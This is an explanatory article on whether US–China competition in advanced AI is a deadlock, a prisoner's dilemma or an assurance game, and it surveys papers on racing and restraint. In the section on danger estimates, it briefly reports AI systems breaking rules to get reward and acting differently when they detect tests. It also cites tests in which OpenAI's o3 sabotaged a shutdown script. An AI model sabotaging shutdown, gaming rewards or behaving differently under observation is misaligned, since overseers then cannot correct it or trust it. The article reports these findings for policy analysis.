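# Deadlock as a model of US–China competition in advanced AI

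## What deadlock is and how it differs from a prisoner's dilemma

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and politicians and commentators often describe their competition as a race. To race here means to develop the most capable AI as fast as possible and accept the risks that speed brings. Holding back, or restraint, can mean anything from halting development of the most advanced systems to limiting a few of them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, offers several models of this competition. In one of them, deadlock, at least one side would rather both raced than both held back, so the two sides have no shared interest in restraint that a treaty could secure. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, both sides race although both would prefer that neither did.

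People who say that Washington and Beijing cannot stop racing may be describing either a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. Some mean that the two governments are trapped in a race both would rather stop. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the competition is "a classic prisoner's dilemma" in which neither country wants to brake first. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong forum post that disputes this view, summarizes it as "We'd like to stop, you see, but we can't." *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reasoning from critics of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant domain. They argue that states might be better off if all of them paused, but each gains by carrying on, so none will pause.

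Other statements express no regret. Lawfare quotes America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 strategy, as calling it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects similar remarks from both American parties, including Senator Ted Cruz's "America has to beat China in the AI race". Although these speakers sound unwilling to stop, a wish to win is compatible with both deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma. It shows that they prefer winning to losing, but not whether they would rather have both countries race or both hold back.

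### Four outcomes, three rankings

Two sides with two choices each can produce four outcomes. A side's payoff is how much it values an outcome. The usual letters for the four payoffs come from the prisoner's dilemma: T for temptation, R for reward, P for punishment and S for the sucker's payoff.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This side restrains | R | S |
| This side races | T | P |

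The names suit the prisoner's dilemma better than deadlock, where a side prefers the "punishment" to the "reward". The same letters still work for both games, because the games differ only in how a side ranks the four outcomes. The numbers below represent only that ranking.

| Game | Ranking, best to worst | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
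| Assurance game (stag hunt) | R, T, P, S | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a side gets 3 from racing and 2 from restraint if its rival restrains, and 1 from racing and 0 from restraint if its rival races. Racing is better either way, so both sides race and get 1 each, although joint restraint would have given them 2 each. In a deadlock, racing is also better either way, because it brings 3 rather than 1 if the rival restrains and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both sides race and get 2 each, whereas joint restraint would have given them only 1 each. In an assurance game, a side does best by copying its rival. Restraint brings 3 rather than 2 if the rival restrains, and racing brings 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are therefore both stable, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

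Two assumptions limit the list to three games. The first is that each side always prefers that its rival restrain (T above P, and R above S). The second is that each would rather race than be the only one to hold back (P above S). Together they rank T above P and P above S, leaving only the position of R to be settled. If R is at the top, the game is an assurance game. If R is between T and P, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and if R is between P and S, it is a deadlock.

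Two comparisons are enough to sort the games. If a side would race even if it knew that its rival would hold back (T > R), the game is not an assurance game. Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma then differ only in whether that side would rather have both race (P > R, deadlock) or both restrain (R > P, prisoner's dilemma).

If Beijing or Washington would keep racing even if the other stopped, the two could be in either a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma. That fact answers the T-against-R question for one side, but a deadlock also requires both sides to prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contains a simple model of a nuclear arms race that illustrates the difference. Building a bomb costs 1, and a side that builds alone can take 2 from the other, so it gains 1 overall and the other loses 2. If both build, each loses 1, and if neither builds, neither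 gains or loses anything. Each side would build even if it were certain that the other would not, because 1 is more than 0. But both would rather have no bombs than a standoff, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

If each government also values being a nuclear power for its own sake, for example for prestige, at 2, then building alone is now worth 3 and a standoff is worth 1, which is better than the 0 of a world without bombs. This change turns the prisoner's dilemma into a deadlock, but an observer would see both governments build in either game.

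A side in a deadlock prefers racing alone (T) to a mutual race (P), and a mutual race to both sides stopping (R). It therefore prefers racing alone to both sides stopping, and would keep racing if its rival stopped. Good evidence that a government would stop if its rival did would rule out deadlock preferences for that government. Evidence that it would keep racing would not settle the question, because a side in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same.

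### From the study of arms races

During the Cold War, many scholars used the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt to explain why states clash. The stag hunt is an older name for the assurance game and comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. Both games suggested that much conflict comes less from aggressive intentions than from anarchy, the absence of any government above states that could enforce their promises. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the two games are usually inadequate models of international cooperation.

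Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*, turned Wagner's doubt into a rule for diagnosing conflict. Medical students learn that hoofbeats more often mean a horse than a zebra, and Oye similarly advised, "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock." By this he meant checking whether the states have any interest in common before asking why they failed to act on it. Oye thought game theorists neglected deadlock because its outcome follows so directly from the preferences that they find little in it to study.

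That explanation matters for the AI debate because the fame of the prisoner's dilemma is not evidence that governments often face one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, recalls that scholars of cooperation had a range of games to choose from, including deadlock, but still worked mainly on the prisoner's dilemma. Jervis, in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, complained that these researchers took preferences as given and did not ask how often such dilemmas occur. Oye's advice is also limited, because a presumption about what to check first cannot settle any particular case.

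A prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock look the same from outside, and theory alone does not settle which one an arms rivalry is. Lichbach (1990), in *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, started from the standard models of Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of the mathematical study of arms races, and asked which games they imply. One version of the models was consistent with the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, but not with that of a stag hunt.

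Oye defines deadlock more broadly than a game in which both sides rank the outcomes T, P, R, S. He requires only that "at least one actor" prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, which in AI means preferring a mutual race to mutual restraint. If only one side has that preference, the deadlock is asymmetric. In Oye's trade example, a government that believes in self-sufficiency prefers closed borders on both sides to open ones, so a free-trading partner cannot offer it an acceptable bargain over openness.

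Suppose one country has deadlock preferences and the other has prisoner's dilemma preferences. Both race. With the numbers from the table, the deadlock country gets 2 and is content, while its rival gets 1 and would prefer mutual restraint. Each reading of "cannot stop" would then be correct for one of the two countries.

For this reason it helps to classify the two governments one at a time. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 1985) does this for nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war. It applies labels such as "prisoners' dilemma" to one side's ranking of outcomes, then combines two rankings to form a game. With three possible rankings per side, there are nine combinations. In five of them at least one side prefers a mutual race, and in four of those five the two sides' rankings differ. Someone who claims a deadlock in Oye's sense therefore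 needs to establish only one government's preferences, while someone who denies it has to make a case about both.

*Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, a follow-up article by Downs and Rocke, states that the existence of an arms race reveals little about each side's preferences. An arms race requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation (P) to reducing its arms alone (S). All three rankings meet that condition, and Downs and Rocke add that each participant may be playing a different game. Chicken is one game that does not meet it. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the worst outcome is that neither swerves, so S ranks above P. Downs and colleagues considered Chicken too unstable to describe a continuing arms race. AI might be an exception if a second racer added enough danger for everyone, and the model by Roussel and colleagues includes cases in which the leading country pauses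 while the laggard races on.

The table also treats the two choices as simultaneous. Wagner objected to models of that sort because he thought each player should be able to respond to what the other does. Downs and colleagues replied that if a state can answer a rival's move within a week, one can model a game each week, and that the structure of preferences is the key. The dispute matters a good deal for the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise of "I will hold back if you do" can leave both sides better off. It matters much less for deadlock, because such a promise can bring a side at most R, and each side already has P, which it prefers.

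### Restraint from what?

R, the payoff from mutual restraint, depends on what the two sides would refrain from. Published work on AI defines restraint in at least three ways. Roussel and colleagues define it as a complete pause in developing superintelligence, and a state that doesn't pause races and accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

In other work, cooperation means a slower pace. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a game where "Safe" development moved a player one step per round and "Unsafe" development moved them one and a half steps. Cooperation can also mean limits on certain systems or uses. Brookings discusses measures under which the two governments would require or prohibit particular behaviours in military AI without restricting the rest of the field.

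P, the payoff when both sides race, is the same whichever agreement is proposed, but R, the payoff when both cooperate, can vary widely. Under a mutual halt, each country would give up whatever growth, medicine and military strength it expects from better AI. It would give up far less under a ban on a few dangerous military uses. A government could consistently prefer such a ban to an unrestricted race, and the race to a halt. It would then have deadlock preferences about the halt but not about the ban.

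Apparent disagreements can disappear in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) claims that both countries have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence. A 2026 piece in Fortune argues that AI competition resembles a stag hunt, but its "stag" is partly the prevention of dangerous mistakes and partly gains from commerce. Either claim could be true even if one of the governments firmly preferred racing to any general slowdown.

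Whether a game is a deadlock can also depend on the period over which payoffs are counted, as an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han shows. In each round the players shared a prize of 4, and playing Safe cost 1. Two Safe players therefore earned 1 each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These payoffs rank T > P > R > S, which Fernández Domingos and Han call a deadlock. Over the whole race, however, a winner who had played Unsafe risked losing everything, and the risk grew with the share of Unsafe rounds. In the version where the risk could reach 60 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 each, against 59 for two who always chose Safe, so the race as a whole was not a deadlock even though each round was.

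Governments can also disagree about what counts as holding back. Oye noted that Washington and Moscow had very different ideas of what would violate their 1970s détente agreement.

### A loss for whom?

In a prisoner's dilemma, both players end up with an outcome that neither wants. Deadlock, also called Prisoner's Delight, does not have this problem. In the numbers above, two sides in a deadlock get 2 each, and no other outcome would make one better off without making the other worse off. An essay on disarmament at E-International Relations applies the model to states that value mutual arming, typically because they want to remain strong military powers, but notes that the result is not the best one for society. A treaty of mutual restraint would offer such states nothing they want unless it came with something else.

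The payoffs in the table are those of the two governments, but the outcome also affects other people. A third country might face the dangers of a hurried race without sharing in the gains, and so might citizens of the racing countries whose leaders give their interests little weight. In an asymmetric deadlock, one of the two governments also loses, because it prefers mutual restraint but cannot get it.

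The players can also misjudge their own payoffs, because states act on the cost they perceive, which, as Roussel and colleagues point out, may differ from the real one. A government that underrates the chance of losing control of its own AI may sincerely prefer a mutual race. It would then be in a deadlock by every definition above, but it would be no safer.

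## The case that at least one side prefers the race

A deadlock requires a government to prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint (P above R), but most reasons people give for racing show only that it would gain by racing alone (T above R). Five arguments are common: that the winner could dictate terms to everyone else, that one side can expect to win, that advanced AI is worth having whatever the rival does, that the danger of losing control of it is small, and that no agreement to hold back would be real. In this section, restraint means that both countries halt work on superintelligence, unless a paragraph describes something milder.

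### A decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI systems began rapidly improving their successors, and that the advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents". In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for "complete world domination".

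The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the winner of the race could dictate terms only with a very large lead, one that gave it something close to what *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls a "strategic monopoly". A strategic monopoly would remove the rival's threat of nuclear retaliation, for instance by revealing where its missile submarines are. The paper distinguishes this from "subnuclear dominance", with which a state might wreck a rival's infrastructure using an AI-enabled cyberweapon, but the rival could still threaten nuclear retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also says that a decisive military advantage requires the ability to undermine nuclear retaliation.

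Suppose the winner of the race can dictate terms to the loser. Let dictating terms be worth 10, the present balance 0 and submitting to a rival's terms −10, and suppose racing reduces each racer's payoff by 1. A side that races alone and wins gets 9, which is better than the 0 it gets if both hold back, so T is above R. If both race with even odds, each has an expected payoff of −1, which is worse than 0. Each side would then race even though both would prefer that neither did, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A side prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, which puts P above R, only if its chance of winning is better than 55 percent.

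The worse losing would be, the more likely a side must be to win before it prefers the mutual race. If submission is worth −20 instead of −10, it needs a 70 percent chance. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". If so, a side has a powerful reason not to be the only one that stops, but also a reason to want nobody to race unless it is very likely to win. Two evenly matched sides could both prefer the race if losing were fairly mild, say −5, because each could then expect 1.5 from racing. But a mild loss is hard to reconcile with the warnings that make the argument urgent.

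In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the strongest form of the racing view before arguing against it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Their payoff table for the racing view gives 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. Because mutual restraint has a higher payoff than a mutual race, they find a prisoner's dilemma rather than a deadlock even on the view they oppose.

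They also doubt that arriving first would bring so much. They argue that the outcome may depend on the gap between the two sides rather than the level either has reached. If AI progress came in numbered steps, a country at step 30 might overpower one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Large gaps are hard to open because a follower can train its own models on a leading model's answers, or steal the leading model. They rate AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced states. A rival that saw itself falling behind could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

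The obvious reply to these doubts is that self-improving AI could turn a lead of months into a gap of many steps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and a government that has lost control of its AI has no advantage. They do not consider any of their doubts conclusive. In their table, the doubts lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, so a side no longer gains by racing when its rival holds back.

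Experts also disagree about whether nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which the same two authors wrote with Matthew Rendall, reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and his co-authors are less sure, and compare such speculation to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

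A decisive lead might also be temporary. *Contain and verify*, a LessWrong discussion of how the competition could end, warns people who want to race not to "miscalculate things as wins that aren't". Reaching superintelligence first would not end the contest if the rival could reach it a year later. The leading side would have to use its lead to stop the rival, possibly by force, and any estimate of the value of winning should account for the downsides of doing so.

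If winning the race brings a smaller advantage than Aschenbrenner thought, each side has less reason to race while the other pauses. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful a catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to be stable. Confidence that superintelligence is achievable has the opposite effect and encourages racing.

### Expecting to win

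With the numbers above, a side with an 80 percent chance of winning expects a payoff of 5 from a mutual race and 0 from mutual restraint, so its lead gives it deadlock preferences.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, come close to this position. They argue that China is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, and that the United States and its allies control inputs China needs, such as advanced chips and the tools for making them. They think that with good policy, much of that control could last closer to ten years than five. They want the United States to go "as quickly as possible" to maintain "technical overmatch", meaning clear technical superiority over its adversaries.

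A leader could lose from mutual restraint even if nobody cheated. A cap on AI capability would stop the leader first, and the follower could then catch up. A complete halt would preserve the gap but end the leader's chance of widening it. Dodge and Hochberg mostly describe a different danger, in which China speeds up while everyone else slows down. This fear of restraining alone (S) would be just as reasonable in a prisoner's dilemma.

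Confidence in winning can justify only one country's preference for the race at a time, at least where losing is as bad as winning is good. Two countries cannot both have a better than even chance of beating each other, so if both prefer the race because they expect to win, at least one of them is wrong.

Governments can easily misjudge who is ahead in AI. It is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and assessments of what it can do are imprecise, so the two sides may reach different conclusions. President Trump has said that the United States leads and will keep leading. If Beijing were equally confident about its own prospects, the two countries could be in a deadlock that better information would end.

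Dodge and Hochberg also describe American and Chinese goals for the world order as "fundamentally at odds". In the extreme case, where each government cared only about its position relative to the other, this would nearly guarantee an asymmetric deadlock. Unless it left their relative positions unchanged, moving from mutual restraint to a mutual race would help one government and hurt the other, so one of them would prefer the race. But this extreme case leaves out disasters that would hurt both countries, and few people on either side of the debate think that AI carries no such danger.

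A lead can also make a government more willing to slow down. Roussel and colleagues find that the pressure to race is greatest when the two sides are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide the result. A country that is far ahead can delay somewhat without losing its lead. Whether it wants to use that time to improve safety or to extend its lead depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

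### Benefits that do not depend on a rival

Faster growth, new medicines and longer lives would be worth having even if a country had no rival. A government that values them enough would lose a great deal under a mutual halt, so it may rank P above R even if it doesn't expect to win. Both governments can have this reason at once without either being mistaken, which isn't true of confidence in winning.

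Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the most developed version. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure disease and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

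(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people can expect to live 60 more. If those years are no better than present ones, the highest acceptable risk is 33 percent by the same calculation.

The simple model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. He then distinguishes a delay before AGI is built from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He assumes safety research would go fastest in the first weeks and months after AGI is built, when researchers can study the real system. So in many of his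 scenarios, the best plan is to build AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

That plan is an argument against a permanent halt, but not for an unrestrained race. Two countries in a close race might be unable to take the pause, because whichever stopped first would risk letting the other get ahead. A government that followed Bostrom's model could be in a deadlock over a permanent halt, because it prefers a mutual race to a mutual halt, and still prefer an agreed pause before deployment to a race without one.

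In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's "single-minded focus on people alive today" and notes that under some versions of the model, an immediate launch is the better choice even at a 95 percent risk of doom. These calculations ignore future generations. Under the simple model, even a launch certain to kill 97 percent of humanity would be acceptable if the survivors each lived another 1,400 years, because average remaining life would still rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom leaves future generations to later work and says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

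Unlike Bostrom, governments also usually put their own citizens first and often care more about the next few years than the next few centuries. In his basic model, giving less weight to distant years makes a longer wait preferable, because most of the 1,400 years are distant. The effect can reverse if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. The paper therefore shows that a preference for the race could be coherent, but it is weak evidence that Washington or Beijing has one.

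Matthew Barnett defends faster AI development in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026) without mentioning China. He expects large benefits for "billions of people alive today" and estimates that a decade's delay would mean nearly a billion deaths that AI-driven medicine might have prevented. That objection to delay would still hold if China agreed to stop too, which makes him a clearer example of someone who prefers the race than most writers who talk about beating China.

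Barnett's preference depends on how much he thinks a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. He says he would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths, far fewer than the nearly one billion he attributes to the ten-year delay. Ten points are equivalent to 800 million, which easily outweighs the deaths from a one-year delay.

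The economic benefits are a less certain reason to prefer a race. In the model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China grow fastest when they cooperate, although each has an incentive not to. Growth is a reason to prefer the race only if the alternative would sacrifice much of what AI could add to the economy. A mutual halt might, but an agreement to avoid sabotage or to slow only the most dangerous work might not.

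### A low estimate of the danger

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, describes an actor with deadlock preferences. Someone who does not believe in the risks of misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) might rush ahead whatever others do, and might also refuse to join "a regime in which everyone slows down". Carlsmith points out that this situation is neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma.

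His own example shows how much depends on the estimate. Suppose a country thinks the chance of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. It would then expect a mutual race to add at least 40 percentage points to the risk compared with mutual restraint. If it put all three figures at 1 percent, it would expect the race to add no risk.

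A low estimate of the risk removes the main reason to want restraint, but a government also needs a reason to rank P above R, such as faster medical progress or a good chance of winning. Without one, two equally matched countries could think AI perfectly safe and still regret spending money on a contest that left neither ahead, like the two bomb-builders in the previous section. Barnett combines low risk with large benefits, which is the strongest case for a deadlock on both sides.

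He thinks the probability of AI causing human extinction is "very low" and that delay "would not meaningfully lower this risk". He argues that planes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them in later versions. He thinks AI is following the same path, since models have become better at doing what users want, and he sees no empirical basis for the idea that their good behaviour is deceptive.

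A related argument is that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to control them. Bostrom's assumption that safety research will progress rapidly once AGI exists fits this view. The need to study advanced systems is a reason to build them eventually, but not to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

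The comparison with lifts and planes also has a weakness, because engineers can ground the fleet and correct the design after a crash, but they may have no such chance after losing control of a system much more capable than they are. Barnett's claim about deception is also hard to maintain on the evidence available in 2026. Rendall and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, and evidence that leading models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. This evidence makes a confident estimate of near-zero extinction risk difficult to defend, though it does not establish that the risk is high.

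Some people take such evidence seriously and still want to race. Dodge and Hochberg describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is very important, yet they want the United States to move as fast as it can. New evidence of danger could end a deadlock that depends on low estimates of risk, but it might do little to persuade people who think a Chinese victory is the greater danger.

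### Doubting that restraint would be real

Many opponents of a pause say China would not keep to it. Dodge and Hochberg write that Beijing "intends to cheat" and call meaningful verification "almost impossible". They say the same AI model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign, which leaves inspectors with nothing to count. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control agreements as precedents.

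The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would work, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since that one took effect. It adds that "unilateral disarmament does not work". But it accepts that AI carries "immense risks" and that the people calling for a pause have identified important problems.

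These are doubts about whether mutual restraint is available. If Washington stopped and Beijing secretly continued, Washington would get S, the payoff from restraining alone. Someone who rejects a treaty for this reason is comparing S with P, the payoff when both sides race. All three games rank P above S, so we can't tell from this objection how that person ranks P against R, the payoff when both sides show restraint. Better inspections could win over someone who fears cheating, but not someone who would dislike the pause even if everyone obeyed it.

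Scott Alexander makes fun of this confusion in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026). In his imaginary dialogue, a supporter keeps proposing a pause that binds both countries, and an opponent keeps replying that America would be foolish to pause alone. The supporter asks in vain whether the real objection is that China would refuse, that it would cheat, or that a pause would sacrifice the benefits of AI. Only the last objection would still apply if China joined and complied. Alexander also quotes the activist group Pause AI, which calls for an international treaty that China would sign too.

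If inspectors could catch every violation of a treaty, an opponent who worried only about cheating should drop the objection. Dodge and Hochberg might not, because a treaty that China obeyed could still deprive the United States of the overmatch they want. They don't believe restraint would hold, but they also seem to prefer that the United States stay ahead.

Reliable enforcement may also create dangers. Bostrom warns that policing a pause could require a strong control apparatus and push the world in a totalitarian direction, or that a short moratorium could become permanent. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power over AI in too few hands. Full compliance by China would not remove these dangers, and strict verification might make some of them worse, so they lower R itself. A government that gave them enough weight could prefer a mutual race to a tightly policed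 halt, and still accept a narrower agreement that needed less policing.

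## The case that both sides would prefer mutual restraint

In several models of the AI race, both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race (R above P), which rules out deadlock. The models differ on whether a government would still race if it knew that its rival was holding back. If it would, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement has to make cheating worse for each side than complying. If it wouldn't, the game is an assurance game, and an agreement mainly has to let each side see that the other is complying.

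Writers were still making the case for restraint late in 2026. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint on frontier AI, the most advanced systems, "the rational choice for each state". Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds the assurance game's condition that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that something also constrains the other. Roussel and colleagues likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

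### A danger both sides share

If both countries speed up by the same amount, neither gains on the other, and both face whatever extra danger the speed brings. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled this at RAND, an American research organisation, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose a "baseline" strategy for developing AGI or an "accelerated" one, which is faster and gives less priority to reducing risk. Restraint therefore means developing AGI carefully rather than stopping, and one of the two countries is certain to build it whatever they choose.

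The country that builds AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B* from adopting it later. Two countries that choose the same strategy have even chances of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. These are the expected payoffs for each side:

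| Outcome | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Racing alone (T) | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* |
| Mutual restraint (R) | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* |
| Mutual race (P) | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |
| Restraint alone (S) | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |

Racing alone is better than mutual restraint if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

A country that accelerates alone gains a better chance of coming first. If that gain is worth more than the shared loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is worth less, mutual restraint and a race are both stable, as in an assurance game.

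Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that holds back alone has a 25 percent chance of coming first. Accelerating alone then gains a country 2, before subtracting the cost of the danger that both countries bear if either one races. The type of game depends on the size of that shared cost. If it is 1, the payoffs are 7 for racing alone, 6 for mutual restraint, 5 for a mutual race and 3 for restraint alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 3, the payoffs in the same order are 5, 6, 3 and 1, which is an assurance game.

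Neither version can be a deadlock, because mutual restraint is always better than a mutual race by exactly *c*. In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues consider a negative *c*, which would make mutual acceleration both the stable outcome and the best one for the two countries. They call this implausible, because it would mean both countries benefited from unaligned or uncontrolled AGI.

Someone who thinks the two countries are in a deadlock need only believe that the benefits of speed outweigh its dangers. The model excludes those benefits because it gives AGI the same value whether or not the countries hurry. For example, it doesn't count the deaths that Bostrom and Barnett blame on delay. It also gives the countries even odds of winning, so it doesn't cover a country that expects to win an unrestrained race. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that unequal payoffs or different perceptions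 of the risk could change the result.

They also have a second version, in which the countries choose a pace round after round until one of them builds AGI. In each round the probability that nobody does so is *p*, and the countries then collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Each gets *C* if both are careful and *D* if both accelerate. If the countries keep to one strategy throughout, the formulas imply that a mutual race is better than mutual restraint when

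(*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*D* − *C*) > *c*.

If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns before it arrives. With a shared loss of 1, both would prefer the race if each gained just over 0.11 more per round by accelerating. So this version allows a deadlock even between governments that accept that racing is dangerous, provided the interim returns from fast progress are high enough.

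Abraham and colleagues concentrate on the opposite case, in which careful development earns more in the meantime. Cooperation can then last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and each country would respond to cheating by accelerating permanently. Careful development might earn more if accidents and public backlash reduced the gains from moving fast. But a government that watches its companies profit from rapid releases could easily expect the reverse, and the model does not establish which is true.

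Root's model of American and Chinese growth, also published by RAND, begins as a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which each country sabotages the other at equilibrium. Root then adds, in turn, "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that might follow from an AGI breakthrough), repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that accumulate and threaten everyone, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. The two governments might then cooperate on nonproliferation.

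The assumption that cooperation produces the most growth rules out deadlock here. However, Root's alternative to cooperation is sabotage, and governments can prefer to avoid mutual sabotage without wanting to slow down. Two governments that both wanted to develop AI at full speed would still be better off if neither wrecked the other's data centres. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma about sabotage and a deadlock about pace. Root's last version is more relevant to the choice between racing and restraint, because the danger in it comes partly from the technology itself.

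The two RAND papers also differ on the effect of repeated interaction, which can support cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues but makes the rivalry worse in Root's. That Washington and Beijing will deal with each other repeatedly is therefore weak evidence about whether they can cooperate. Another RAND essay, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

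*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a bleaker prisoner's dilemma, in which each country expects to lose by deploying AGI even if it comes first, but expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. Both therefore race into what the paper calls the "suicide region", and a voluntary pause fails because it doesn't change those incentives. The paper uses this to explain why the United States and China are accelerating, even though standard investment theory predicts that players facing so much uncertainty will wait.

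A simpler explanation for the two governments' acceleration is that they expect to gain from it, so it is not evidence that either regrets the race.

### Survival before supremacy

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the racing view's premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this advantage makes a race too dangerous to want. They use "restraint" to mean that neither country runs a project to build superintelligence. Other AI development could continue, and the United States could still try to keep a general technological lead.

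They describe three dangers that a country would have to survive to win. The first is war. A system that could defeat a nuclear power would threaten that power's existence, so a rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the system was ready. A rival that was racing would already understand the stakes, and the progress of such a large project would be hard to hide. A rival with a good chance of winning the race itself would have no such motive to attack, but it would leave the leader no time to spare for safety.

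The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman say that a decisive advantage would make it more likely and more harmful, though they do not estimate how likely it is. A system that could overwhelm any military could also overwhelm the country that built it. Such a system would probably have to improve very quickly to get that far ahead of every competing system, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it.

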